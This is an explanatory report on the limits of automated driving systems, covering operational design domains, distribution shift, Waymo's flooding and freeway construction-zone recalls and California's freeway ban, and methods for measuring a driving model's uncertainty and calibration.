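# Uncertainty awareness and continual learning in automated driving systems

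## What limits does an automated driving system have?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole job of driving, within stated conditions, without a human driver. The best-known examples are robotaxis. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for such systems in June 2026. Developers build an ADS largely by machine learning, so its behaviour comes more from recorded examples than from rules written by engineers. Because those examples are finite, a system that drives well on most days may drive badly on a day that differs from them in a single respect.

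*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary and sorts driving automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver support, the technology steers, controls speed, or does both, while a person watches the road and does the rest of the driving. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over a few seconds after an alert. At Level 4 the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop without human help. Level 5 requires the same, with no restrictions on where and when the system can drive.

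Under a regulation on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, only an automated driving system (ADS) may let the driver disengage from driving, because only an ADS can manage every situation that one would reasonably expect within its stated conditions. Product names can be misleading. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, as sold in 2025, was driver support because it needed constant supervision. The difference matters because a supervising driver can catch the technology's mistakes, whereas a robotaxi has to detect its own limits or rely on someone outside the car.

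### From sensors to steering

Most systems divide the work into stages. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from sensing through perception and planning to control, with predictions of what other road users will do linking perception to planning.

Automated driving systems usually combine several sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company's cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, its lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser pulses, and its radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust that would obscure a camera's view. Perception turns these readings into a model of surrounding objects, their positions and the free space between them. Prediction estimates where each road user will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path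 and a speed, and control converts them into steering, braking and acceleration. Waymo's cars also carry a detailed map, which the company treats as one more input.

Errors at one stage of the system carry over to later stages. If perception labels a person on an electric scooter as a pedestrian, prediction will assign them a walking pace, and the planner may have the car pull out in front of them. This can happen even when prediction and planning work as designed, because their input is wrong.

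In a modular design, engineers specify what each stage passes to the next, for instance a list of objects with speeds. They can then test each stage separately, but later stages do not receive any information the list leaves out. An end-to-end model is a single neural network that maps raw sensor data directly to driving commands. In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) write that end-to-end models perform and generalise better but are harder to explain and need extensive retraining to adapt. They see current research moving to a hybrid that keeps recognisable parts but trains them together.

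Waymo has also moved from many specialised modules to a few large models. It rejects a pure end-to-end design because it is hard to see how such a network reaches a decision, and it adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo has an interest in defending its own architecture, but the rival approaches may be more alike than the companies' arguments suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds strong similarities in how Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems.

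A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes the merging a step further. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it to produce driving actions, often with written reasoning. Its advantage is general knowledge that driving logs don't supply. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a system that checks only for free space would drive past, while a vision-language model can supply the signal to turn round or take another route. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so it pairs one with a fast network that fuses the sensor readings. A diagram of the combined model in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists text prompts, rationales and driving actions, so the distinction between this hybrid and a VLA model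 is not sharp.

### Data, model and design domain

An automated driving system has at least three limits, which may not coincide.

An automated driving system is limited by its training data, which lack some situations and contain too few cases of others. Ullrich and colleagues regard driving datasets as inherently incomplete because the world keeps changing and the set of rare situations has no definite end. Collecting more data reduces these gaps but does not eliminate them.

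The model limits the system when the trained network cannot do the task despite plentiful examples. One cause is the onboard computer, which cannot run Waymo's largest models, so the company trains smaller ones to imitate them. Another cause is what the model can express. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which perception reports similar free space ahead. One is a highway with a traffic jam in the right-hand lane, and the other is a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just as lessons end. On the school street, children may run out between the parked cars, so the permitted speed may be too fast. If perception passes on only free space, the planner receives the same input in both scenes, however many school streets the training data contain.

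The operational design domain (ODD) is a different kind of limit because people set it. It is the set of conditions the developer designed the system for, including road types, weather, speeds, times of day and places. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A regulator can also legally restrict a system to part of its ODD.

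Suppose a developer includes light snow in the ODD, but only two of every thousand hours of training data show snow. In light snow, the vehicle is inside its ODD but near the edge of its training data. Conversely, a street one block beyond the service area may have the same lanes, signs and traffic as the streets inside it. The model would probably drive there just as well, but the street is outside the ODD, so the vehicle should not drive there.

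Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways starting 11 November 2026. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier and had run them since, with a break of some months. The ban put these roads outside the permitted area overnight, though the software was the same. The department acted because the cars kept entering active construction zones. The ban covered ordinary stretches of freeway that were familiar to the system, as well as construction zones that it had been permitted to enter but could not handle reliably. An outsider cannot tell from the incidents alone whether the data or the model fell short.

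A vehicle can get stuck even inside its ODD. In its standard, SAE International describes a Level 4 vehicle that encounters unannounced construction within its ODD and cannot find a way around it. A person at a remote location sends the vehicle a new path, which it then drives itself. SAE calls this remote assistance.

It can also be unclear when a system has left its ODD. In another of SAE's examples, a highway system requires visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues, using its map and the vehicle ahead as guides. When they later disappear for longer, it hands over to the human. The written requirement doesn't specify how long the lines can be obscured before the system is outside its ODD, so the ADS has to determine that while driving. A written ODD is therefore useful only to the extent that the system can detect the conditions it names.

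### Distribution shift

A statistical model's accuracy on new data depends on those data coming from the same source as its training data. Distribution shift occurs when the data in use differ from the training data. Ullrich and colleagues warn that performance can then drop quickly and drastically.

X is the input, such as a camera image, and Y is the right answer, such as "cyclist" or "this person is about to cross". P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer is right, and P(Y | X) is the probability of an answer given the input. Three forms of shift matter most for driving.

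In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a model trained on dry Californian streets may be used in snow for the first time. Pedestrians now wear hoods and snow hides the kerb, but the car should still brake for a person in the road.

In the second form, called target shift, the frequency of each kind of situation, P(Y), changes, while each kind of thing looks the same as before. Suppose a company moves its cars from a city with few cyclists to one with many. At dusk the camera picks up a vague shape that, in this invented example, a cyclist is four times as likely as a pedestrian to produce. If pedestrians outnumber cyclists twenty to one in the old city, the odds that the shape is a cyclist are 4 to 20, a chance of one in six. If they outnumber cyclists only two to one in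 the new city, the odds are 4 to 2, a chance of two in three. A model that still relies on the old city's proportions will label these shapes as pedestrians and be wrong about most of them, although no individual cyclist looks unusual.

In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes but P(X) does not, so the same input has a different meaning. Ullrich and colleagues note that pedestrians interact with traffic differently around the world. For example, a woman who stands at the kerb and looks at an approaching car will almost certainly wait in one country, but in another she expects the car to stop and is about to step out, even though the two images could be identical.

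These shifts rarely occur one at a time, and a move from Phoenix to Oslo in January would bring all three types. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that recognising a shift matters more in practice than naming its type, since engineers seldom know the process that generates the data. That seems right for snow but is less convincing for concept shift, where the image may look ordinary and a check for strange images would find nothing. Detecting concept shift then requires other evidence, such as the country the car is in or a run of failed predictions.

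### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty, one of two kinds that affect a driving model, lies in the situation itself, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a man standing at a crossing with his phone in his hand may or may not step out, and he may not have decided yet. Ullrich and colleagues point out more generally that no system can know other road users' goals and decisions with certainty. A sharper camera that showed where the man was looking might reduce the uncertainty, but another million recordings from the same camera would only give a more exact estimate of how often people in his position cross, say 40% of the time.

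Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and suitable data could reduce it. For example, if a three-wheeled delivery cart turns into the road and the training data contain no such vehicle, the model has not learned how wide the cart is, how sharply it turns or whether it can reverse. A few hundred examples might be enough for the model to learn this.

Slowing down and leaving room is sensible for both kinds of uncertainty, but only the recording of the cart is worth sending back to the developers. Researchers have formulas that try to estimate how much of each kind is present. A network can still give a high confidence score when it lacks knowledge, for example by labeling the cart "car" with a score of 0.98. Neither kind of uncertainty shows where the ODD ends. A model can be confident and correct on a forbidden street that resembles many permitted ones, even though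 the vehicle should not be there.

Two more terms concern what happens once a system reaches a limit. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that the system or a person brings the vehicle to when a trip cannot or should not continue. Continual learning means training a model on new data over time while keeping what it learned before.

### Why rare situations are common

A single driver can go a lifetime without meeting a burning car or a sofa in the fast lane, but a fleet drives enough miles to meet both. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a total of more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and Waymo puts the total through June at 271.3 million. That is an increase of about 50 million miles in thirteen weeks, or a little under 4 million a week. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the current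 pace as more than 4 million a week.

On average, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter a one-in-a-million-mile event about once every 83 years. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week would encounter it four times a week, which fits Waymo's remark that its cars handle "one in a million events" every week.

Adding up different kinds of event has a larger effect. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each ten times rarer, at one in 10 million miles. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles, which for the fleet means 400 a week, or nearly 60 a day. The single driver meets one about every ten months, almost always of a different kind. A few situations make up most of driving, and a very long list of others, each negligible alone, makes up the rest. Engineers call this the long tail. The rates here are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. Nobody has a complete list of the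 kinds of event or a measured rate for each.

The same arithmetic limits what a company can learn by driving more. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If a kind of event happens on average once in that distance, and events occur independently, the chance that it never happened in those miles is about 37% (e⁻¹). If there are many such kinds of event, more than a third of them would be missing from Waymo's record, and most of the others would have happened only once or twice.

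That calculation optimistically assumes that the cars' problems are independent. A snowstorm or road closure affects every car in the area at once, and the cars all run nearly the same software, so they share the same weaknesses. Popa reports that three Waymo vehicles drove into the same construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026.

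## What happens on the road when a limit is missed?

An automated driving system can fail at a limit in two ways. It may not detect that conditions have changed and drive on as usual, or it may detect the change and respond badly. Better perception, maps or training data can help with the first problem but do little for the second, where the system already had the information and the planner used it poorly. Both failures end with the car somewhere it should not be, so a bystander can't tell them apart.

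Recall filings provide some of the evidence. When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The descriptions are short, and companies are writing about their own failures, but they sometimes include what the car had detected. The number of vehicles recalled can be misleading, because Waymo's cars share their software and a single event can lead to a recall of thousands. Waymo can carry out a recall without bringing the cars to a garage, because it owns them and can update their software or restrict where they drive.

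### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's system. The report defines the defect as a failure to stop on faster roads, where the car only slows after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

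This is the clearest public case of a system that recognised a limit and acted wrongly. Waymo's filing does not say why the car kept going, so any explanation is inference. Slowing down may have been a compromise between stopping and carrying on. Lower speed helps in a shallow puddle because it improves grip, but it does not keep the car out of deep water.

Whether a car should stop depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Let p be the chance that the water is impassable, F the harm of driving into impassable water, and S the harm of stopping when the water is passable. Stopping is the better choice when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × S. If, for illustration, F is fifty times S, the car should stop whenever p is above about 2%. A car that puts the chance at 10% should therefore stop, even though the water is nine times as likely to be passable as not. A system could estimate p very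 well and still drive into the flood if its designers had set the threshold too high. Stopping also carries risks. Another driver may run into a car that stops on a 40 mph road, and cars that stop too readily block streets, as Waymo's did at dark traffic lights during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025.

Waymo applied an interim remedy on the day of the event. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This shrank the operational design domain (ODD) but did not change how the car responded to water. Recognising the limit now depended on people and forecasts rather than on the car. That should work for a predicted storm over a road known to flood, but it would not help with a burst water main in dry weather. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. NHTSA replied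 that the report lacked a description of the remedy and required an amended version.

### Construction zones on freeways

The flooding recall rests on one event. The evidence on construction zones is larger and harder to sort.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version Waymo submitted on 2 July, describes thirteen entries into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, a car failed to recognise a ramp closure sign, drove past it and entered a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

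On 18 May, seven cars on San Francisco Bay Area freeways passed through gaps in a line of cones into the neighbouring lane, where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

By Waymo's account, the Phoenix entries were failures of recognition. It attributes the Bay Area entries to the system wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first cause is a failure of action. Suppose debris lies in the car's lane and the only open space is behind a row of cones. A planner that penalises hitting debris much more heavily than crossing cones will steer into the closed lane, even if perception has labelled every cone correctly. Engineers could distinguish the two causes by checking each drive's log for a construction zone detected before the car changed course. Waymo does not say how many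 of the seven cars each cause applies to.

The cars also had to recognise different things in the two groups of events, a closure sign at a ramp in Phoenix and a line of cones beside a moving lane in the Bay Area. "Construction zone" is one entry in a written ODD, but it covers many situations, and measures that deal with one may not help with another.

The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, according to the filing. Press reports gave rounded or different counts. All the vehicles carry the fifth-generation system and can drive on freeways without a human driver.

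The remedy addressed both kinds of failure. Waymo updated the software to recognise freeway construction zones better and to give them more weight against other hazards. The updated cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone, so they respond to uncertainty without needing a firm identification. Outside the software, Waymo improved its handling of planned construction and gave its remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that has entered a zone. It began installing the update on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

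### The autumn entries and California's ban

Even after the remedy, Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed with cones for construction. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven incidents.

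Sources disagree about the date of the best-known case, the three entries near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, citing a state spokesperson. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the entry in the previous week, which is consistent with the recall documents' account of three cars on 9 November. If the later date is right, the Burlingame cars entered the closure after the update meant to keep them out. Whichever date is right, three cars entered a closure somewhere on 9 November, after that update.

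In a second incident that week, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police cars drive slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Rivers adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the system mistook the patrol cars for ordinary slow traffic or identified them and tried to overtake anyway. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The improvement may not have applied to a traffic break on an open freeway.

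These two incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to impose the freeway ban. The department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment made the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". He also pointed out that the new incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions taken after the events of 18 May. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action.

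Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. It described the step outside California as temporary, to "evaluate our performance", in a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The cars had been using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November the company filed recall 26E086. Rivers reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles of both generations, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and that Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy at the end of the month. In the interim, as with flooding, Waymo is keeping the cars out of the conditions they handle badly.

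The public figures don't show whether the June update reduced the risk, or by how much. The filings describe thirteen entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Rates can't be calculated from these counts because neither the number of freeway miles nor the number of construction zones that the cars passed correctly is public for either period. The fleet was also larger by autumn, freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring, and the spring count is incomplete, since Waymo refers in the filing to "these and other events". The update may have cut the risk per construction zone by a large factor. The autumn entries do show that the remaining risk was large enough to cause entries within weeks in a fleet of this size, and that Waymo's testing before the return to freeways had not led it to hold the cars back.

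### Recognition that does not last

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over intersections where a person directs the traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in the collision behind this recall, a car followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed the software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

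Here the system recognised the special condition and at first acted correctly, but it went wrong once the evidence was out of view. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a truck assumes that the officer is still there and that the last signal still applies. An automated system has to store that assumption explicitly or learn it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns a similar lapse, in which cars stopped for school buses and set off again too early. Besides checking for a limit at each moment, the system therefore needs a rule for when a limit it has recognised stops applying.

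### Tempe and the human backup

In the first pedestrian death caused by an automated test vehicle, both kinds of failure occurred within six seconds. An Uber test car with a safety operator at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

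The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The changing labels were a sign that the system's classification was uncertain, but it was not designed to respond to them by driving more cautiously.

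About 1.2 seconds before impact, the system identified a collision risk that its permitted braking could no longer avoid. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to prevent needless hard braking on false alarms. During that second the car did not brake, and the design relied on the operator to step in. The operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

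Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-support system, also relies on a person as backup. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the system after four crashes in reduced visibility, including sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA examined whether the system, in about 2.4 million vehicles, could detect poor visibility and respond properly. When a camera is blinded, the supervising driver can compensate only by seeing the hazard unaided or getting a warning early enough to act. In glare or fog, the driver may see little better than the camera, so the backup is weakest when the system needs it.

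### What an average crash rate covers

Waymo has a strong overall safety record despite these failures. The company compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports the company's claim, as of June 2026, of thirteen times fewer crashes with serious injury or worse over more than 170 million miles, a reduction of about 92%. Alvarez's article for Waymo put the reduction at 94% over 220 million miles, and Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95%.

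Chance does not explain a gap that wide over that many miles. The gap could be inflated if the human benchmark is a poor match for the cities and roads where Waymo drives, but the benchmark would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten to erase the advantage. For the mix of driving the cars have done, the figures are good evidence that they seriously injure people far less often than human drivers do.

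The mix of driving conditions limits the conclusion. An average crash rate R is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is the crash rate in one condition and each w is that condition's share of the miles. When w is small, even a very high r hardly changes R. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over some distance and the robotaxis had 5. One condition makes up a thousandth of the miles, and in it humans crash at their usual rate while the robotaxis are ten times as dangerous as humans. Humans would then have a tenth of a crash in that condition and the robotaxis one. The company would report a 95% reduction overall. Without that condition it would report 96%, so the robotaxis' much higher crash rate there changes the reported figure by only one percentage point.

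With the same numbers, an interim remedy that keeps the cars out of the bad condition raises the average from 95% to 96%, although the cars drive no better than before. Withdrawing from flooded roads and freeways is sensible and protects people. But the average then describes driving only within a scope that Waymo keeps adjusting, and the hardest conditions are the most likely to be excluded.

Crash statistics also leave out near misses. The eleven autumn incidents involved no collision, so the miles driven in them lower Waymo's crash rate. Yet a car that passes road workers at speed could kill someone on the twelfth occasion even if it hurt nobody on the first eleven. Regulators saw the incidents as evidence about that risk before any such crash had happened.

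This helps explain how Waymo and the California DMV could stress opposite things about the same fleet. Waymo's case is about the average risk to everyone on the road, and by that measure the ban could do harm if Waymo's passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. The DMV's case is about construction workers, who are a tiny part of the public but bear most of the danger when a car enters a closed lane, so their risk could rise even while the average falls.

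TNW objects to treating construction zones as rare, since they are a daily feature of American freeways. If Waymo's fleet returned to freeways, it would keep encountering them, however little they affect its average.

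## How can a driving model measure its own uncertainty?

To decide whether to stop at a flooded road, a car needs to estimate the probability that the water is impassable. Any neural network that classifies images outputs numbers between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities, but a planner can rely on them only if they match how often the network is right. Ordinary training does not ensure this, especially in conditions missing from the training data.

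### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class it was trained to recognize. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. With two classes, the outputs depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives the leading class 88%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. The formula has no term for how closely the input resembles the training data, and no option for "none of these". A three-wheeled cart with a windscreen and headlights can get a high score for "car" because the network learned those features from cars.

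Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that overconfidence grows with distance from the training data in ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. The units of a ReLU network pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that moves outward far enough eventually stays in one region, according to a result in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023). As it moves farther out within that region, the gaps between class scores almost always keep growing, and confidence approaches 100%.

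Pixels have a maximum brightness, so no real image lies infinitely far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence on images therefore cannot become arbitrarily high. The theorem still shows that developers cannot count on low confidence in strange conditions unless they train for it, though it does not prove that a network will be overconfident on a snowy street. Hein and colleagues trained networks for this, and the networks became less confident far from the training data without making more errors on the original task.

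### Measures of calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

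ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections have an average confidence of 90% and 80% of them are correct, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 60% and 55% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

A model with a low ECE can still produce confidence scores that are useless to the planner. If half of all detections are real, a model that assigns 50% to every one has an ECE of zero, but the planner can't use its scores to tell real detections from false ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.25 for this model. A model that correctly assigns 90% to one half of the detections and 10% to the other half also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.09.

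If a system can decline to answer, the risk-coverage curve is more informative. It plots the error rate on the cases the model answers against the share of cases it answers. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 cases. If it declines the 20 cases with the highest uncertainty, and these contain 8 of the errors, the error rate on the rest falls to 2.5%. If uncertainty were unrelated to error, the rate would stay near 10%. A related measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, which is 50% when uncertainty is no better than chance at separating them.

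All these measures describe a model on one set of data. In the earlier example of the vague shape at dusk, a model that is well calibrated in the city with few cyclists is badly calibrated in the city with many.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is several models trained for the same task. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods for driving perception, describes the usual method, in which engineers train each model on the whole dataset from a different random start, then average the outputs. The models should agree when the data are sufficient to determine the answer but may disagree when they aren't, so the disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

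Entropy puts numbers on this. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The disagreement term is a mutual information, the average amount one would learn about the answer by finding out which member's probabilities to use. Researchers commonly treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) credits Depeweg and colleagues with introducing this split in 2018.

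Suppose four ensemble members each estimate the probability that a shape at the roadside is a pedestrian. If all four output 0.5, the average is 0.5 and its entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If the members instead output 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each member's own entropy is only about 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits are disagreement. A planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish the two cases. A car that ran only one member of the second ensemble would get a near-certain answer, either that the shape is a pedestrian or that it isn't.

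An ensemble of six networks needs about six times the training of a single network and, unless the networks share parts, six times the computing in the car. That is a heavy load for an onboard computer that already cannot run its developer's largest models. *The Road to Safety* describes a design that needs less computing because several output heads share one network body. The heads still make separate predictions, so engineers can calculate how much they disagree.

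Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake, which can happen because the members are trained on the same data and usually have the same architecture. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, note that members often converge to similar functions. Four networks that never saw a three-wheeled cart in training may all classify it as a car with 98% confidence, so their disagreement will be close to zero.

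### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that a network does not depend too much on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network several times and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The car stores one model instead of six, but it still has to run several passes per image, which takes longer unless they run in parallel. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which engineers choose. Running more passes gives a more precise estimate of the spread but does not make it a better guide to what the model has not learned.

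Both methods worked well in a simple driving task. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested them on a lane-keeping network in a simulator. More than 70 simulations, with bad weather, darkness and deliberately damaged networks, produced over 250 failures. An alarm went off whenever uncertainty rose above a threshold set in normal driving. Both methods gave warnings several seconds before failures. Ensembles caught most failures without false alarms, even with few members.

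Object detection is harder. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. They compared the plain detectors with six-member ensembles, six dropout passes, and isotonic regression, which corrects a finished model's scores by fitting a rising step function from raw confidence to the observed share of correct detections. They fitted a separate function for each class of object. Accuracy in the table is mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, and all figures are percentages.

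| Method | Camera ECE | Camera accuracy | Lidar ECE | Lidar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 8.6 | 38.3 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.5 | 36.9 | 16.5 | 51.8 |
| Ensemble | 9.1 | 33.2 | 16.0 | 50.8 |
| Isotonic regression by class | 3.0 | 38.3 | 1.9 | 54.5 |

The ensembles used six times as much computing power and performed worse on every measure. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the worse results to the step that combines the members' outputs. Lane-keeping networks are easy to compare because each produces a single steering value, but a detector produces many boxes, and software must first work out which boxes from different members refer to the same object. In crowded scenes, the software merged neighbouring cones and barriers. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of combining boxes than against ensembles in general, but anyone building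 an ensemble of detectors still has to find a reliable way to match the boxes.

Isotonic regression takes almost no compute to run, but it learns its correction from ordinary data. Artificial corruptions to the images and lidar data raised the camera detector's ECE from 3.0% to 7.4% and the lidar detector's from 1.9% to 7.1%. Both were still much lower than the uncorrected detectors' 13.0% and 22.5%.

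The paper's proposed correction also uses density, which measures how close the network's internal representation of an object is to those of correctly detected training objects. This allows it to adjust scores for unfamiliar objects differently. When the input was corrupted, the method lowered the camera detector's ECE only from 7.4% to 7.2%. It helped more when the detector was trained on data from Boston and tested on data from Singapore, lowering ECE from 5.1% to 3.6%.

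These figures also leave out missed objects, a dangerous kind of error, because a detector's ECE covers only the boxes it outputs. If the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, there is no box or confidence score to include in the calculation.

### Estimates from a single pass

To avoid repeated passes, developers can train a network to output its uncertainty along with its answer. For a quantity such as the distance to a car, the network outputs a best estimate f and a variance σ². Training minimises

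(y − f)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the true distance. A large variance reduces the penalty for a big error but adds to the second term, so the network does best by reserving large variances for cases where it tends to err. Beemelmanns and colleagues gave their detectors such an output and checked how often the true position fell inside the stated ranges. For the camera detector, the average gap between stated and actual frequency was 4.4 percentage points, against 28.9 for the ensemble and 35.9 for dropout.

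This variance mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by the blur of distant objects. The network learns it from the training data, so the estimate can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

Evidential networks are also designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Instead of one probability per class, the network outputs a positive number αₖ for each class k, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ / S, where S is the sum of all the α values. For "pedestrian or not", outputs of (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give 50%, but S is 100 in the first case, which represents plenty of evidence that such shapes are pedestrians half the time, and 2 in the second, which represents almost no evidence.

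In *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, Hammam (2026) built a driving-camera network with a Dirichlet layer and used a low S as a sign of an unknown object. Hammam reports that the network made fewer overconfident misclassifications than baseline models and divided images into objects more accurately. Hammam defines real-time operation as allowing no extra computation in use, which makes the approach attractive for a car.

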